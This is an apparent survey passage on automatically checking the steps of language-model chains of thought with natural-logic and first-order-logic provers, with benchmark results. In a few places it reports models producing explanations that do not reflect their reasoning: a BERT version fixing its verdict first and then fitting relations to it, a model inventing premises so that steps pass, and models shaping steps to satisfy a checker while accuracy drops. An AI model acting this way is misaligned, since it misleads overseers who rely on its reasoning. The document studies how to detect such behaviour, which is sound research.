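A proof is less useful to inspect if the network assigned the proof's relations to fit a verdict it had already reached. In *Neuro-symbolic Natural Logic with Introspective Revision for Natural Language Inference*, Feng, Yang and colleagues (2022) found a clear case of this while developing a model for ordinary NLI.

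Their model predicts a relation for each phrase of the hypothesis. Unlike ProoFVer, it then uses a separate parser to project each relation and joins the results by rule. It learns by trial and error, sampling a sequence of relations and receiving a reward if they produce the right verdict. As in ProoFVer's training proofs, wrong relations can still lead to the right verdict, and the model is then rewarded for them.

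Feng and colleagues reduce the problem with a method they call introspective revision. During training, a program replaces some of the sampled relations with ones based on WordNet, preferring changes that lead to the right verdict. If the verdict is still wrong, the program looks for a single change that corrects it. The model then learns from both the original and the revised sequence.

On MED, the set of monotonicity problems, the model was 66.7% accurate, compared with 60.7% without the revisions and 44.8% for GPT-2, the language model it builds on. It scored two points lower than GPT-2 on a general NLI test, partly because the parser that does the projection made errors. Its proofs were still unreliable, with only 52% of the intermediate results matching the correct ones on problems that require two edits.

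Feng and colleagues chose GPT-2 because it reads from left to right. When it labels a phrase, it cannot see what follows, if anything, so it cannot safely postpone a decision. They also tried BERT, which reads the whole hypothesis at once. In 82% of the cases that people examined, the BERT version tended to decide the verdict at the first phrase and then choose relations that preserved it. For example, it would label the first phrase as alternation and every later phrase as equivalence, regardless of where the contradiction was. People found its explanations adequate in 29 of 100 cases, compared with 80 for the GPT-2 version.

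ProoFVer's network also reads the whole claim and all the evidence before it writes the first relation. Nothing in its design prevents it from deciding in advance, though this does not show that it does.

### What "faithful by construction" guarantees

Krishna and colleagues describe ProoFVer as faithful by construction, meaning that it computes its verdict only from the proof it displays. Whether a chain of thought reflects how a model reached its answer is a separate question. Being faithful by construction is not enough to make a proof reliable, because other conditions must also hold.

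The automaton guarantees that the verdict follows from the relations, and anyone can repeat its work by hand. This is an advantage over an explanation that a model writes alongside its answer, which may have no connection to the answer.

The spans also have to represent the claim and the evidence fairly. Constrained decoding guarantees that ProoFVer copies the words correctly, but the network still selects which words to compare. In one example, the claim was that North Vietnam existed "from 1934 to 1940", and the dates in the evidence were 1945 and 1976. ProoFVer compared the start dates and the end dates separately, which lost the fact that a start date and an end date together describe a single period. It labelled both pairs as alternation, so the automaton returned "not enough information".

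The relations must also be correct, and nothing guarantees that they are. Another claim was that the song "Hot Right Now" "is mistakenly attributed" to DJ Fresh. ProoFVer paired these words with "is a single by" and labelled them forward entailment, so it judged a false claim to be supported. It wrote the same relations when Krishna and colleagues removed "mistakenly". The proof faithfully shows how the automaton reached its verdict, and a careful reader can find the wrong relation, but the program cannot detect it.

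Finally, explaining why the network wrote those relations requires evidence about the network itself. The BERT version of Feng and colleagues' model also computed its verdict from the relations, so it was faithful by construction in the same sense. But the relations did not show which part of the sentence led the network to its decision.

In *SoK*, a survey of formal methods for fact-checking, Kekatos, Nestoridis and colleagues (2026) consider ProoFVer's faithfulness more important than its gain in accuracy. They also write that ProoFVer ensures, within the language it covers, that the evidence entails the published justification. This claim is too strong, because the constraints ensure that the justification quotes the evidence, but entailment also requires the relations in the proof to be correct. For example, the evidence that *Psych* is a comedy drama does not entail a proof that it is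 neither.

The survey is more convincing on how researchers test these systems. Kekatos and colleagues point out that none of the standard fact-checking benchmarks includes correct proofs, so a system that derives its verdict gets the same score as one that guesses the same label. This may be why ProoFVer could lead a public ranking while writing so many wrong relations. The survey includes work up to August 2026, but the latest systems it covers in this line of research are QA-NatVer, TabVer and Zero-NatVer. Its search was not exhaustive, so it may have missed later ones.

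A step checker could still use models like these to propose proofs if another program checks the relations. A trivial rule that treats identical spans as equivalent would correct all of ProoFVer's errors on pairs of identical spans. WordNet and the projectivity signatures could confirm many other relations, although no database lists every paraphrase.

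## Testing checkers on the steps of a chain of thought

A fact checker compares one claim with some evidence, but a chain of thought can mix several kinds of inference. Suppose a text contains the sentence "Every bird in the sanctuary was tagged", and a model writes these steps:

1. Every bird in the sanctuary was tagged, so every owl in the sanctuary was tagged.
2. Every owl in the sanctuary was tagged, so every owl in the sanctuary was marked.
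3. Hoot is an owl in the sanctuary, so Hoot was marked.
4. The rangers bought twelve tags at 3 euros each, so the tags cost 36 euros.

The monotonicity calculus proves step 1 in four lines:

- owl ≤ bird (assumption)
- owl in the sanctuary ≤ bird in the sanctuary (monotone replacement)
- every bird in the sanctuary ≤ every owl in the sanctuary (antitone replacement)
- every bird in the sanctuary was tagged ≤ every owl in the sanctuary was tagged (pointwise rule)

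Step 2 works the same way. "Every" is upward in its predicate, so "tagged" can be replaced with the broader "marked", assuming that tagging a bird is a way of marking it. The text doesn't state this, nor does it state that owls are birds. A strict test of groundedness would reject both as premises, so a checker has to treat word meanings as a separate input.

Step 3 lists only the premise that Hoot is an owl in the sanctuary, but its conclusion also depends on step 2, which has to be added as a premise. With both premises, a tableau like LangPro's proves the conclusion easily. It starts by assuming that Hoot was not marked. Since every owl there was marked, either Hoot is not an owl there or Hoot was marked. The first option contradicts the premise about Hoot, and the second contradicts the assumption.

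The calculus cannot express step 4, because it has no rule for multiplication. A calculator could confirm that 12 × 3 = 36, and the result could be given to the prover as an equivalence between two phrases, but then the calculator, not the prover, would be checking the multiplication.

Suppose the model writes "Most birds in the sanctuary were tagged, so most owls in the sanctuary were tagged". No rule allows replacing the noun after "most", so the checker rejects the step. This is correct, since the rangers may have tagged 90 sparrows and none of the 10 owls.

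| Inference | Missing input or rule | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Every bird to every owl | None, given owl ≤ bird | Proved |
| Tagged to marked | None, given tagged ≤ marked | Proved |
| Hoot was marked | The conclusion of step 2 | Proved once someone adds it |
| The tags cost 36 euros | Any rule for multiplication | No proof, although the step is valid |
| Most birds to most owls | Any rule for the noun after "most" | No proof, and the step is invalid |

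The last two rows have the same result, so a checker that reports only "accepted" or "rejected" would treat correct arithmetic like a fallacy. A separate label for steps that contain something the rules do not cover would help.

### Getting the model to list its premises

Omissions like the one in step 3 are common even when people write the reasoning. In *Verifying Human-Written Reasoning References* (Ansari and Liza, 2026), a solver tested 386 human-written derivations for problems from FOLIO, a dataset of logic problems about realistic situations. Each step names the premises it relies on. Only 52.3% of the derivations passed completely. Of the 230 steps that did not follow from their named premises, 191 did follow once the solver had all the problem's premises. Ansari and Liza traced only 21 of the other 39 failures to human reasoning errors, and the rest to faulty translations or mistakes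 in the dataset. A checker should probably test each step against its named premises and against the whole text, and tell the reader when the step follows only from the whole text.

In 2023, Ling and colleagues tried to make a model name its premises and then check itself. Their format, Natural Program, is unrelated to natural logic. The model numbers the facts in the question and cites the facts each step uses by number. To check a step, the same model receives a new prompt with only that step and the facts it cites, and answers "yes" or "no". In one chain, GPT-3.5 correctly subtracted 0.35 inches of rain from 0.81 but cited only the sentence that contains the 0.35, and the check caught the omission.

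The test used 50 valid and 50 flawed chains from each of six datasets. When GPT-3.5 read a whole chain at once, it approved 97% of the valid chains but caught only 7% of the flawed ones. Checking step by step, it approved 85% of the valid chains and caught 54% of the flawed ones. This is a large improvement, but about a third of the chains it approved were still flawed.

Current models would surely do better than GPT-3.5, but Usmanova, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *SymStep*, object to the design itself, because a model that checks its own work can miss its own errors and biases. Ling and colleagues report a case that fits this objection. In a question about how many pennies Melanie has, GPT-3.5 took "pennies" to mean an amount of money instead of the coins. It converted her ten quarters into 250 pennies, and the check did not catch the misreading.

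SymStep replaces the self-check with a program that keeps a grid of the remaining possibilities in a logic puzzle and rejects any claim that contradicts an earlier one. The procedure is fixed, but it tests consistency instead of entailment. Usmanova and colleagues acknowledge that a made-up claim can pass if nothing contradicts it. A consistency test would accept the step from a claim about "most birds" to the same claim about "most owls", since both can be true together.

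### A benchmark of labelled steps

To measure how well a checker detects entailment, someone has to label many steps by hand. Sadeddine and Suchanek did this for 5,194 steps in 1,409 chains, marking whether each step is valid and whether it is grounded. They took the problems from four datasets:

| Dataset | Kind of sentence | Origin of the chains | Chains | Steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProofWriter | Short and repetitive, such as "All red things are cold" | The dataset, with added errors | 447 | 2,262 |
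| ProntoQA | Invented words, such as "Every gorpus is a sterpus" | Language models | 150 | 438 |
| FOLIO | Varied sentences about realistic situations | Language models | 612 | 1,714 |
| EntailmentBank | Scientific facts in varied wording | The dataset, with added errors | 200 | 780 |

The original ProofWriter and EntailmentBank chains contain no mistakes, so Sadeddine and Suchanek added some by negating a sentence, replacing a sentence with an irrelevant one, or deleting a premise. They used the same 149 ProofWriter chains three times with different errors, so the dataset is less varied than its size suggests. About 41% of the steps come from the language models Mixtral, LLaMa2 and LLaMa3.

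Natural logic easily detects some kinds of errors that the models themselves make. In one ProntoQA chain, LLaMa3 started from the premises that Sam is a tumpus and that every wumpus, brimpus or gorpus is a tumpus. It concluded that Sam is a wumpus, brimpus or gorpus. This step replaces a term with a narrower one in an upward position, so the calculus cannot prove it.

The benchmark is easier than an ordinary chain of thought in that a checker doesn't first have to find the steps. The prompt required the models to write labelled premises and a single conclusion for each step, and to use only sentences from the passage or earlier conclusions as premises.

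Sadeddine and Suchanek compared several ways of checking validity. The crudest accepts every step in a chain whose final answer is right. Another gives the premises and conclusion of each step to an NLI model. They also ran a symbolic parser written for ProntoQA. Another method, LINC, has a language model translate each step into first-order logic for a theorem prover. The comparison also included their own method, VANESSA.

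### How VANESSA works

VANESSA treats whole clauses as the units of its proofs. In *Neuro-Symbolic Logical Reasoning with Textual Entailment*, Sadeddine and Suchanek (2026) show it solving a small puzzle. In the puzzle, whoever likes bread also likes at least one of chocolate and cheese. People who enjoy tomatoes can't bear the thought of cheese. Lisa loves tomatoes more than anyone else the speaker knows, and she is a fan of bread. The question is whether Lisa is fond of chocolate.

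The program proceeds as follows:

1. It replaces pronouns with the names they refer to.
2. It parses each sentence and splits it at words like "and", "or" and "if". Words like "anyone" become a variable, so the first sentence turns into "if X likes bread, then X likes chocolate or X likes cheese".
3. It makes a copy of each rule for every individual in the text, here with "Lisa" in place of X.
4. It looks for entailments and contradictions between clauses.
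5. It searches for a proof of the conclusion, working forwards from the premises and backwards from the conclusion.

In its symbolic mode, VANESSA links two clauses in step 4 only if they are identical. Otherwise an NLI model decides. The proof about Lisa has fourteen lines, and four of them come from the NLI model. The table gives them in slightly simplified wording:

| Clause in the proof | Clause that the NLI model derives |
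|---|---|
| Lisa is a fan of bread | Lisa likes bread |
| Lisa is a great tomato lover | Lisa likes to eat tomatoes |
| Lisa hates the very thought of cheese | Lisa does not like cheese |
| Lisa likes chocolate | Lisa is fond of chocolate |

The rest is plain logic. Lisa likes chocolate or cheese, and she doesn't like cheese, so she likes chocolate. Without the four links the proof is impossible, so the symbolic mode cannot find it. A reader can check all four links in a few seconds.

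VANESSA tests only the pairs of clauses that could connect one rule to another or to the conclusion. If it tested every pair, a mistake by the NLI model could let it bypass a rule. For example, suppose the premises are "if A then B" and C, and the NLI model wrongly predicts that C entails B. The program could then prove B without establishing A.

VANESSA also restricts the logical rules. In standard logic, any true statement B makes "if A then B" true, so "If all pigs can fly, then the Earth revolves around the Sun" counts as true. VANESSA proves "if A then B" only when A is needed to derive B. A similar restriction stops it from deriving arbitrary conclusions from a contradiction. The restricted rules are sound but not complete.

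On LLaMa3's FOLIO chains, replacing VANESSA's solver with a conventional one, which lacks these restrictions, lowered precision from 0.81 to 0.69, only slightly above the 0.67 that accepting every step would have given. This is probably because the NLI model's mistakes can make the premises contradict one another, and a conventional solver accepts any conclusion from contradictory premises.

Like a natural-logic prover, VANESSA avoids a full translation into symbols, but it is not one because it has no rules for the inside of a clause. A natural-logic prover edits words within a clause and uses polarity to determine which edits are safe. To check the step from "every bird" to "every owl", VANESSA needs a link from "X is an owl in the sanctuary" to "X is a bird in the sanctuary". Its symbolic mode would reject the step because the two clauses differ by a word, but an NLI model should find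 the link easily.

The difference is more serious for "most". VANESSA's published list of patterns has none for this word, so "Most birds in the sanctuary were tagged" would remain a single clause. Whether it entails the sentence about owls would then depend on the NLI model alone, whereas the calculus settles this by rule. However, VANESSA can combine several premises and reason with "or" and "if", which NatLog and NaturalLI cannot do in general.

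### Precision and recall on single steps

The results below are for LLaMa3's chains on FOLIO and for the EntailmentBank chains with negated sentences. The first row follows from the share of valid steps in each set.

| Method | FOLIO precision | FOLIO recall | EntailmentBank precision | EntailmentBank recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accept every step | 0.67 | 1.00 | 0.47 | 1.00 |
| Accept if the final answer is right | 0.72 | 0.69 | 0.47 | 0.87 |
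| NLI model (LLaMa3) alone | 0.74 | 0.89 | 0.67 | 0.99 |
| LINC | 0.87 | 0.55 | 0.76 | 0.26 |
| VANESSA, symbolic | 0.97 | 0.26 | 0.78 | 0.04 |
| VANESSA with LLaMa3 | 0.81 | 0.64 | 0.76 | 0.69 |

A right answer is weak evidence that the steps are valid. Accepting reasoning only when its answer was right raised precision on FOLIO by just five percentage points over accepting all reasoning, and it did not help on EntailmentBank.

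The symbolic mode was the most reliable on FOLIO but missed about three quarters of the valid steps. Its recall depends mostly on how much the wording varies. It found nearly every valid step on ProofWriter, whose sentences repeat the same phrases, but its recall was about 0.6 on ProntoQA and 0.04 on EntailmentBank. It accepted only about nine steps on EntailmentBank, too few for its precision of 0.78 to be a reliable estimate.

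One EntailmentBank step combines "Hunting an animal can cause that animal to be extinct" with "A sloth is a kind of animal" to conclude that hunting sloths can cause sloths to be extinct. This step replaces a term with a narrower one, which gives a natural-logic prover an advantage over string matching. But the prover would have to interpret "an animal" as "any animal" and link "that animal" back to it. Other steps in the dataset rely on looser paraphrase, which the natural-logic calculus does not cover without extra information.

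Sadeddine and Suchanek use the F₀.₅ score to favour precision, but it does not favour precision enough here. On LLaMa3's FOLIO chains, the symbolic mode scores 0.62 and VANESSA with LLaMa3 scores 0.76, but accepting every step scores 0.72. The symbolic mode is still the better choice for anyone who wants to leave accepted steps unread. It accepted about 110 of the 606 steps, and the error analysis lists one wrong acceptance, which would put its precision above the published 0.97. VANESSA with LLaMa3 accepted about 320 steps, 61 of them wrongly.

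The symbolic mode's mistake came from parsing, not logic. LLaMa3 had written "Not applicable" as both a premise and the conclusion of a step. VANESSA's parser turned each into an empty sentence, and because the two empty sentences were identical, the program counted one as entailing the other. A rule that rejects empty sentences would prevent this.

For the version with LLaMa3, Sadeddine and Suchanek attribute 50 of the 61 errors mainly to the NLI model and 11 mainly to parsing. One error was on the step that inferred that Djokovic is a professional tennis player because he is an athlete. Another step inferred that Djokovic is well paid from the premises that he is a Grand Slam champion, that celebrities are well paid and that all Oscar-nominated actors are celebrities. VANESSA accepted this step because the NLI model derived "Djokovic is a celebrity" from "Djokovic is a Grand Slam champion".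 Djokovic is a celebrity, but that does not follow from the premises.

Natural logic offers some protection against such errors. Going from "Djokovic is an athlete" to "Djokovic is a professional tennis player" replaces a term with a narrower one in an upward position. This gives reverse entailment, so the prover rejects the step. The lexical relation depends only on "athlete" and "professional tennis player", so knowledge about Djokovic cannot affect it. This protection disappears if a neural network reads the whole sentence before choosing the relation, as ProoFVer, which Krishna and colleagues trained, does when it writes proofs.

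Groundedness was much easier to check than validity. On LLaMa3's FOLIO chains, searching the passage for each premise word for word had a precision of 1.00 and a recall of 0.88. VANESSA with LLaMa3 raised recall to 0.97 with a precision of 0.98. The instruction to use only sentences from the passage probably made this easier, because the checker has little to interpret when a model copies its premises.

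### Five steps in a row

Most readers want to know whether they can trust a whole chain. Suppose a chain has five valid steps, and a checker accepts each with a probability equal to its recall. If the outcomes are independent, the checker accepts the whole chain with probability recall⁵. Under the same assumption, if a checker has accepted all five steps of a chain, the probability that all five are valid is precision⁵. The FOLIO figures give:

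| VANESSA on LLaMa3's FOLIO chains | Accepts all steps of a valid five-step chain | All five accepted steps are valid |
|---|---|---|
| Symbolic | 0.26⁵ ≈ 0.1% | 0.97⁵ ≈ 86% |
| With LLaMa3 | 0.64⁵ ≈ 11% | 0.81⁵ ≈ 35% |

The symbolic mode had a recall of 4% on EntailmentBank, and at that rate it would accept about one valid five-step chain in ten million. A checker would need a recall of about 98% on each step to accept 90% of such chains.

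The independence assumption is too strong. Steps in the same chain tend to share vocabulary and style, so a checker that can handle one is more likely to handle the next. If the symbolic mode accepted every step in 26% of the chains and none in the others, its recall on single steps would still be 26%, but it would accept 26% of whole chains instead of 0.1%. The true figure should lie between these two.

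A later experiment gives a rough idea of where. When VANESSA answered FOLIO questions directly, with no chain of thought, its symbolic mode correctly answered only 3% of the questions whose answer was "yes" or "no", but it made no mistakes on those it answered. With Ministral 3 as the NLI model, it answered 36% correctly, with a precision of 71%. This task differs from checking a chain of thought because VANESSA has to find the whole proof itself, but both require every step to hold.

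The precision figures are too low for a model that makes fewer mistakes than LLaMa3. VANESSA with LLaMa3 wrongly accepted about 30% of the invalid steps. If 95% of a model's steps were valid and the checker's error rates stayed the same, its precision would rise from 81% to almost 98%. Five accepted steps would then all be valid 88% of the time, compared with 77% for five unchecked steps. But a better model's errors may be harder to detect, which would make the gain smaller.

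### The missing test of natural logic

As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a test of a natural-logic prover on the steps of a chain of thought. Other step-level tests exist. For example, *Beyond Correctness* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2025) tests the output of ten models, but it translates every sentence into first-order logic.

*PCRLLM* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) is probably the closest work. A language model writes each step as two premises, a rule and a conclusion, and a program then checks the step against a formal logic. The logic derives from the syllogism and works on sentences like "S is a type of P". However, the problems are computer-generated, have only two steps and use code names as terms.

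A step can also pass this check without being valid. The logic includes a rule for abduction, which is reasoning from a shared property to a possible explanation, with a degree of confidence attached to the result. If tennis players are athletes and Djokovic is an athlete, this rule allows the conclusion that Djokovic is a tennis player. Li and colleagues chose the logic partly because it can represent uncertainty, but a checker for deductive steps would have to disable such rules.

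LangPro's high precision on ordinary NLI problems gives some reason to expect the same here. In *Solving Textual Entailment with the Theorem Prover for Natural Language*, Abzianidze traces LangPro's rare false proofs mainly to wrong word senses and mistakes in the datasets' labels. Recall is harder to predict, because FOLIO's sentences are longer than those in SICK and often combine several conditions.

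The experiment would take fairly little work, because each of the 606 steps that LLaMa3 wrote for FOLIO already has premises, a conclusion and a validity label, the form of input that Abzianidze built LangPro to take. Running LangPro on these steps would show whether looking inside clauses finds many valid steps that string matching misses and, if so, whether precision stays near 0.97.

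## Checking steps by translating them into first-order logic

Natural-logic provers remain untested on chains of thought, but several groups have checked such chains by translating them into first-order logic. In a step called autoformalization, a language model writes a formula for each sentence. A solver, which is a program that tests whether formulas can all be true together, then checks whether the conclusion follows. The translation requires no hand-written grammar, and solvers can combine any number of premises and do simple arithmetic.

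In first-order logic, "Every dog barked" becomes

∀x (Dog(x) → Barked(x))

which reads "for every x, if x is a dog, then x barked". The solver knows nothing about dogs. It treats "Dog" and "Barked" as arbitrary symbols, so any connection between two words has to appear in a formula.

Early systems translated a whole problem at once. *Prove What You Can* (Canoğlu and Qara, 2026) describes how LINC, a system from 2023, translates the problem several times, runs a prover on each version and takes the majority verdict. A single bad formula can make a whole translation useless, so newer systems translate and check one step at a time.

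### One step through VeriCoT

Feng, Weir and colleagues (2025), in *VERICOT*, explain their step checker with a chain about a boy called Charlie. He was born in 2005 and lives with his parent Bob, and a document grants benefits to children under 21 who live with a parent. The chain's second step is "Charlie is at most 18 years old in 2023". By then, VeriCoT has already accepted a formula for the first step, which includes birthYear(charlie) = 2005. It then proceeds as follows:

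1. A language model tries to write the new step with the symbols already in use. None of them expresses age, so the attempt fails. The model adds a symbol for a person's age in a given year and tries again, which gives age(charlie, 2023) ≤ 18.
2. The solver checks whether the accepted formulas contradict this one. They don't.
3. The solver checks whether the accepted formulas entail it. They don't do that either, because no formula connects age with year of birth.
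4. The language model looks for missing premises in the question, the document or common sense. Here it proposes that a person's age is at most the current year minus the year of birth. The program would discard this premise if it contradicted an accepted formula.
5. The solver checks again. Since 2023 − 2005 = 18, the step now follows, and the program accepts both the step and the new premise.

If the model still can't express a step after three rounds of adding symbols, or keeps making syntax errors, VeriCoT records the step as untranslatable and moves on to the next. A chain passes only if every step follows, so one untranslatable step makes the chain fail even if its reasoning is good.

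VeriCoT also distinguishes steps that contradict the accepted formulas from steps that lack support. Feng and colleagues write that the claim "Charlie is at most 15" would be a contradiction. But with the premise above, it would only lack support, because an age of 10 satisfies both the premise and the claim. To get a contradiction, the program would also need a lower limit above 15 on Charlie's age.

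The chain's third step is that a child of 18 or younger who lives with a parent qualifies. The solver derives this from the document's rule about children under 21. A natural-logic prover could make the same inference by editing one phrase, because "under 21" is in the condition of a rule, which is a downward position. But the prover would need a separate fact stating that "18 or younger" is narrower than "under 21", while the solver can derive this by arithmetic.

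Supplying premises matters a great deal to VeriCoT's results, which come from chains written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet:

| Dataset | Chains that passed | Passed without supplied premises | Right answers among passed chains | Right answers among all chains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProofWriter (short rules) | 45.2% | 3.3% | 94.1% | 75.8% |
| BioASQ (biomedical questions) | 25.3% | 2.9% | 84.3% | 81.4% |
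| SARA (tax law) | 15.2% | 0.6% | 87.0% | 80.0% |

The fourth column, which Feng and colleagues call precision, is the share of passed chains with the right answer. It doesn't measure whether the steps are valid. Passed chains were more likely to have the right answer, but on BioASQ the difference was only three percentage points. When the model could revise failed chains using VeriCoT's error reports, the pass rate on ProofWriter rose to 60.1%, but the share of passed chains with the right answer fell to 90.1%.

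The supplied premises are also a risk, because the language model looks for premises that would make the step follow and may invent them, as it did with the false rule about sales in the Zelda chain. A second language model can review the premises. On the tax-law chains, it judged 84% of the common-sense premises acceptable. So the solver checks validity mechanically, but checking groundedness still depends on a language model's judgement.

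### Keeping only the steps that a prover accepts

Canoğlu and Qara's system, Hybrid Reasoning, uses checked steps to answer questions. A language model writes a list of steps, citing the premises or earlier steps that each one uses, and gives a verdict of "true", "false" or "uncertain". The system then translates one step at a time, with only the statements that step cites, and runs a theorem prover on it. It drops any step that the prover can't prove, but doesn't treat the failure as evidence of a mistake.

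The program keeps the model's verdict if it is "true" or "false". If it is "uncertain", the prover tries to prove the hypothesis, and then its negation, from the original premises and the accepted steps. In one problem, Bob is cold and red, and the hypothesis is that he is green. Grok 4.3 correctly concluded that Bob is smart, then stopped and answered "uncertain". Four more steps show that he is furry, big, kind and therefore not green, and the prover found the answer "false".

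The table gives average accuracy over five models from different companies, including GPT-5 Nano and Grok 4.3:

| Method | FOLIO | ProverQA | ProofWriter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hybrid Reasoning | 88.4% | 78.8% | 96.8% |
| Logic-LM | 83.1% | 73.9% | 81.6% |
| LINC | 78.0% | 64.8% | 96.4% |
| One translation of the whole problem | 77.5% | 71.5% | 97.2% |
| Chain of thought, unchecked | 80.9% | 65.0% | 87.0% |

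Logic-LM, another 2023 system that translates whole problems, fell back on a chain of thought in this test when the translation failed. ProverQA's problems need six to nine reasoning steps, more than the other two datasets. Hybrid Reasoning's lead is largest on FOLIO and ProverQA, where translating a whole problem often goes wrong. The lead is smaller on ProofWriter, whose short, repetitive sentences are easy to translate in one go.

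Most of the improvement over the model's own verdicts comes from having the prover attempt the problem itself, rather than from the checked steps. On ProverQA, the model's verdicts were 65.0% accurate. Letting the prover work from the original premises alone raised this to 77.0%, and adding the accepted steps raised it to 78.8%. In the problem about Bob, too, the prover didn't need the model's one correct step. But checking the steps did prevent errors. The prover turned 89 correct "uncertain" verdicts into wrong ones when the program added every step unchecked, compared with 19 when the program added only accepted steps.

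Across all the datasets, the prover changed 378 verdicts, 326 of them correctly and 52 incorrectly. Of the 52 incorrect changes, 19 were harmful because they replaced a correct verdict, and the other 33 replaced one wrong verdict with another.

The prover accepted 93% of the steps overall but only 85% on FOLIO, which has the most natural wording. It rejected 3% of the steps that the models labelled as going from "A" and "if A then B" to "B", but 29% of those labelled as rewordings. One rejected step went from "Beijing is located in Northern China" to "Beijing is not located in southern China". The prover had no formula stating that nothing is in both places. Natural logic takes the relation between "northern" and "southern", which is alternation, as an ordinary input, so the proof works like the one from "Stimpy is a cat" to "Stimpy is not a dog". It is unclear whether a checker should accept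 the step, since FOLIO labels this problem "uncertain".

The prover tests only whether a step follows from the statements it cites, so an accepted step can also rest on a rejected one. On FOLIO, 12.8% of the accepted steps did. A checker for whole chains would have to trace each conclusion back to the text.

### LogicTrack, VeryTrace and SymStep

VeriCoT and Hybrid Reasoning both wait until the model has finished. *LogicTrack* checks each step before the model writes the next one, so that an early mistake doesn't spread. It gives each step s a score,

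score(s) = λ · fidelity(s) + (1 − λ) · verification(s)

where λ is a weight between 0 and 1. Fidelity is 1 if the premises come from the text or are acceptable common sense and don't contradict one another, and 0 otherwise. Verification is 1 if the solver proves the conclusion and 0 if it refutes the conclusion or can't read the formulas. If the solver can do neither, the step gets partial credit. When the score is too low, the model has to write the step again with the solver's feedback.

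With this method, GPT-4o-mini's accuracy on ProofWriter rose from 54% to 80%. But accuracy did not always improve when more steps passed the check. On FOLIO, the share of Gemini 2.5's steps that failed the check fell from 76% to 28%, while its accuracy fell slightly, from 79% to 78%. On LogiQA, a set of exam-style logic questions, GPT-4o-mini's share of failed steps fell from 46% to 16% and its accuracy from 62% to 55%. This may be because the models learned from the feedback to write steps that are easier to translate. Many of Gemini's original failures on FOLIO were also probably translation errors, since it is unlikely that three quarters of its steps were invalid when 79% of its answers were right.

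*VeryTrace* (Zhong, Tanriverdi and colleagues, 2026) adds checks on calculations. It turns a chain of reasoning into a kind of program, in which a step such as "twelve tags at 3 euros each cost 36 euros" becomes an expression that a computer can evaluate. A language model still judges the deductions. The program itself did about 81% of the checks on calculations in competition mathematics, but only about 3% in stories about family relationships. In a separate test on school mathematics, VeryTrace accepted 9.7% of the flawed solutions and rejected 11.4% of the correct ones.

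A model that sees the reasoning while it translates the problem may leave out a condition that the reasoning violates. To prevent this in VeryTrace, Zhong and colleagues have one model extract the facts and conditions from the problem alone before another model translates the reasoning. This raised success on robot-planning tasks from 88% to 95% but made little difference on the family stories.

SymStep avoids most of the translation by restricting what the model can write. In a logic puzzle, each step has to take a form such as "Alice, pet, Cat", which a simple program can read. Usmanova and colleagues report that SymStep with hints solved 34 of 35 puzzles, while the same model solved none with an ordinary chain of thought. The hints, which name the question in the grid that is closest to being settled, seem to matter more than the checking. On six puzzles run three times each, the model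 solved every run with hints alone and 72% of runs with checking alone. The restricted format suits puzzles with a fixed list of people and properties, but most chains of thought have no such list.

### A valid proof of the wrong statement

A solver can check only the formulas it receives. Suppose a chain contains the step "Only members can vote, and Ann is a member, so Ann can vote". This is invalid, since Ann may be a member who is too young to vote. The right translation of the first premise is

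∀x (CanVote(x) → Member(x))

and from this and Member(ann) nothing follows about whether Ann can vote. If the language model reverses the formula to

∀x (Member(x) → CanVote(x))

then CanVote(ann) follows immediately. The proof is valid, but it shows that Ann can vote if all members can, which is a different question. The solver has no way to notice, because the reversed formula is well formed and contradicts nothing. This is the gap that Pollack described between checking a proof and knowing what it proves.

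Canoğlu and Qara found a real case in ProverQA. One premise is that everyone who either thinks outside the box or brings joy to adults can express themselves. In the dataset, "either ... or" is meant to exclude people who do both, but GPT-5 Nano translated it to include them. Other premises imply that Michelle thinks outside the box, and one states that she cannot express herself. Under the intended reading, she must also bring joy to adults, and further steps lead to the conclusion that she is not creative. The mistranslated premises contradict each other, and because a contradiction entails everything, the prover proved the statement it was testing, that Michelle is creative.

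Contradictions of this kind caused 41 of the 52 wrong changes of verdict. Another 28 changes also rested on contradictory formulas but happened to be right. If the program had given no answer whenever the premises contradicted each other, 96% of its changes on ProverQA would have been right, instead of 78%. Its accuracy would have dropped by 1.5 points because it would also have lost the answers that were right by chance, but that trade is clearly worthwhile for a step checker.

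LangPro already has such a safeguard, since it answers "neutral" when the premises contradict each other. But natural logic would not have removed the original ambiguity, because a natural-logic prover also needs a rule for "or", which must either include or exclude the case where both options hold.

### How well and how consistently models translate

Canoğlu and Qara report fairly recent results on translation quality when a whole problem is translated once. On ProofWriter, all of the prover's "true" and "false" verdicts were right, and it found about 96% of the true and false hypotheses. On FOLIO, its "true" verdicts were right 91% of the time and its "false" verdicts 99% of the time, but it found only 71% of the true hypotheses and 62% of the false ones. As with natural-logic provers, precision was high but recall was limited, because one missing link can prevent a proof.

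The missing premise is often one that connects two symbols. In a ProverQA problem about a snake called Forest, GPT-5 Nano used one symbol for "snake" and an unrelated one for "carnivorous snake". The text never states that Forest is a snake, although any reader would assume it. The prover could reach the right conclusion only after someone added that Forest is a snake and that, if he is carnivorous, he is a carnivorous snake.

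Translation quality also varies by model. LINC's accuracy on ProverQA ranged from 49% with Qwen 3.5 Flash to 74% with Grok 4.3. Qwen got 76% when it answered the questions directly, so it evidently could handle the problems but not LINC's form of translation. This comparison gives little indication of how often a model translates the same sentence differently from one run to the next. LINC uses a majority vote to deal with such differences, but voting doesn't help if most of the translations contain the same mistake.

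*SymDiag* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) translates each step twice, once directly and once from a stricter restatement. If the two translations differ widely, or if an apparent mistake disappears after a rewording that keeps the meaning, the system attributes the problem to the translation instead of the reasoning. This can catch accidental slips, but a model that misunderstands "only" could reverse the implication in both formulas.

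Asking a language model to grade the translation seems a weak safeguard. Zhong and colleagues had a language model rate the faithfulness of 400 translations from 1 to 10. The average rating was 7.7 where VeryTrace's verdict on the chain was correct and 7.6 where it was wrong.

### Checking the translation itself

*FOL-Proof* (Clark and Katz, 2026) uses a grammar to check a language model's translation of a sentence into first-order logic. The English Resource Grammar, which linguists wrote by hand, produces the possible analyses of the sentence, and a fixed program turns each supported analysis into a formula. A solver then tests whether the language model's formula is logically equivalent to any of these formulas. If it is, FOL-Proof certifies the translation. It rejects the translation only if it has searched all the analyses and found no match, and otherwise it abstains.

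Many sentences have more than one correct formula. "Every student read a book" can mean that each student read some book or other, or that they all read the same book. Clark and Katz cite audits of translation datasets in which up to 48% of sentences had more than one legitimate reading. A test that compares a translation with a single reference answer would wrongly reject some correct formulas.

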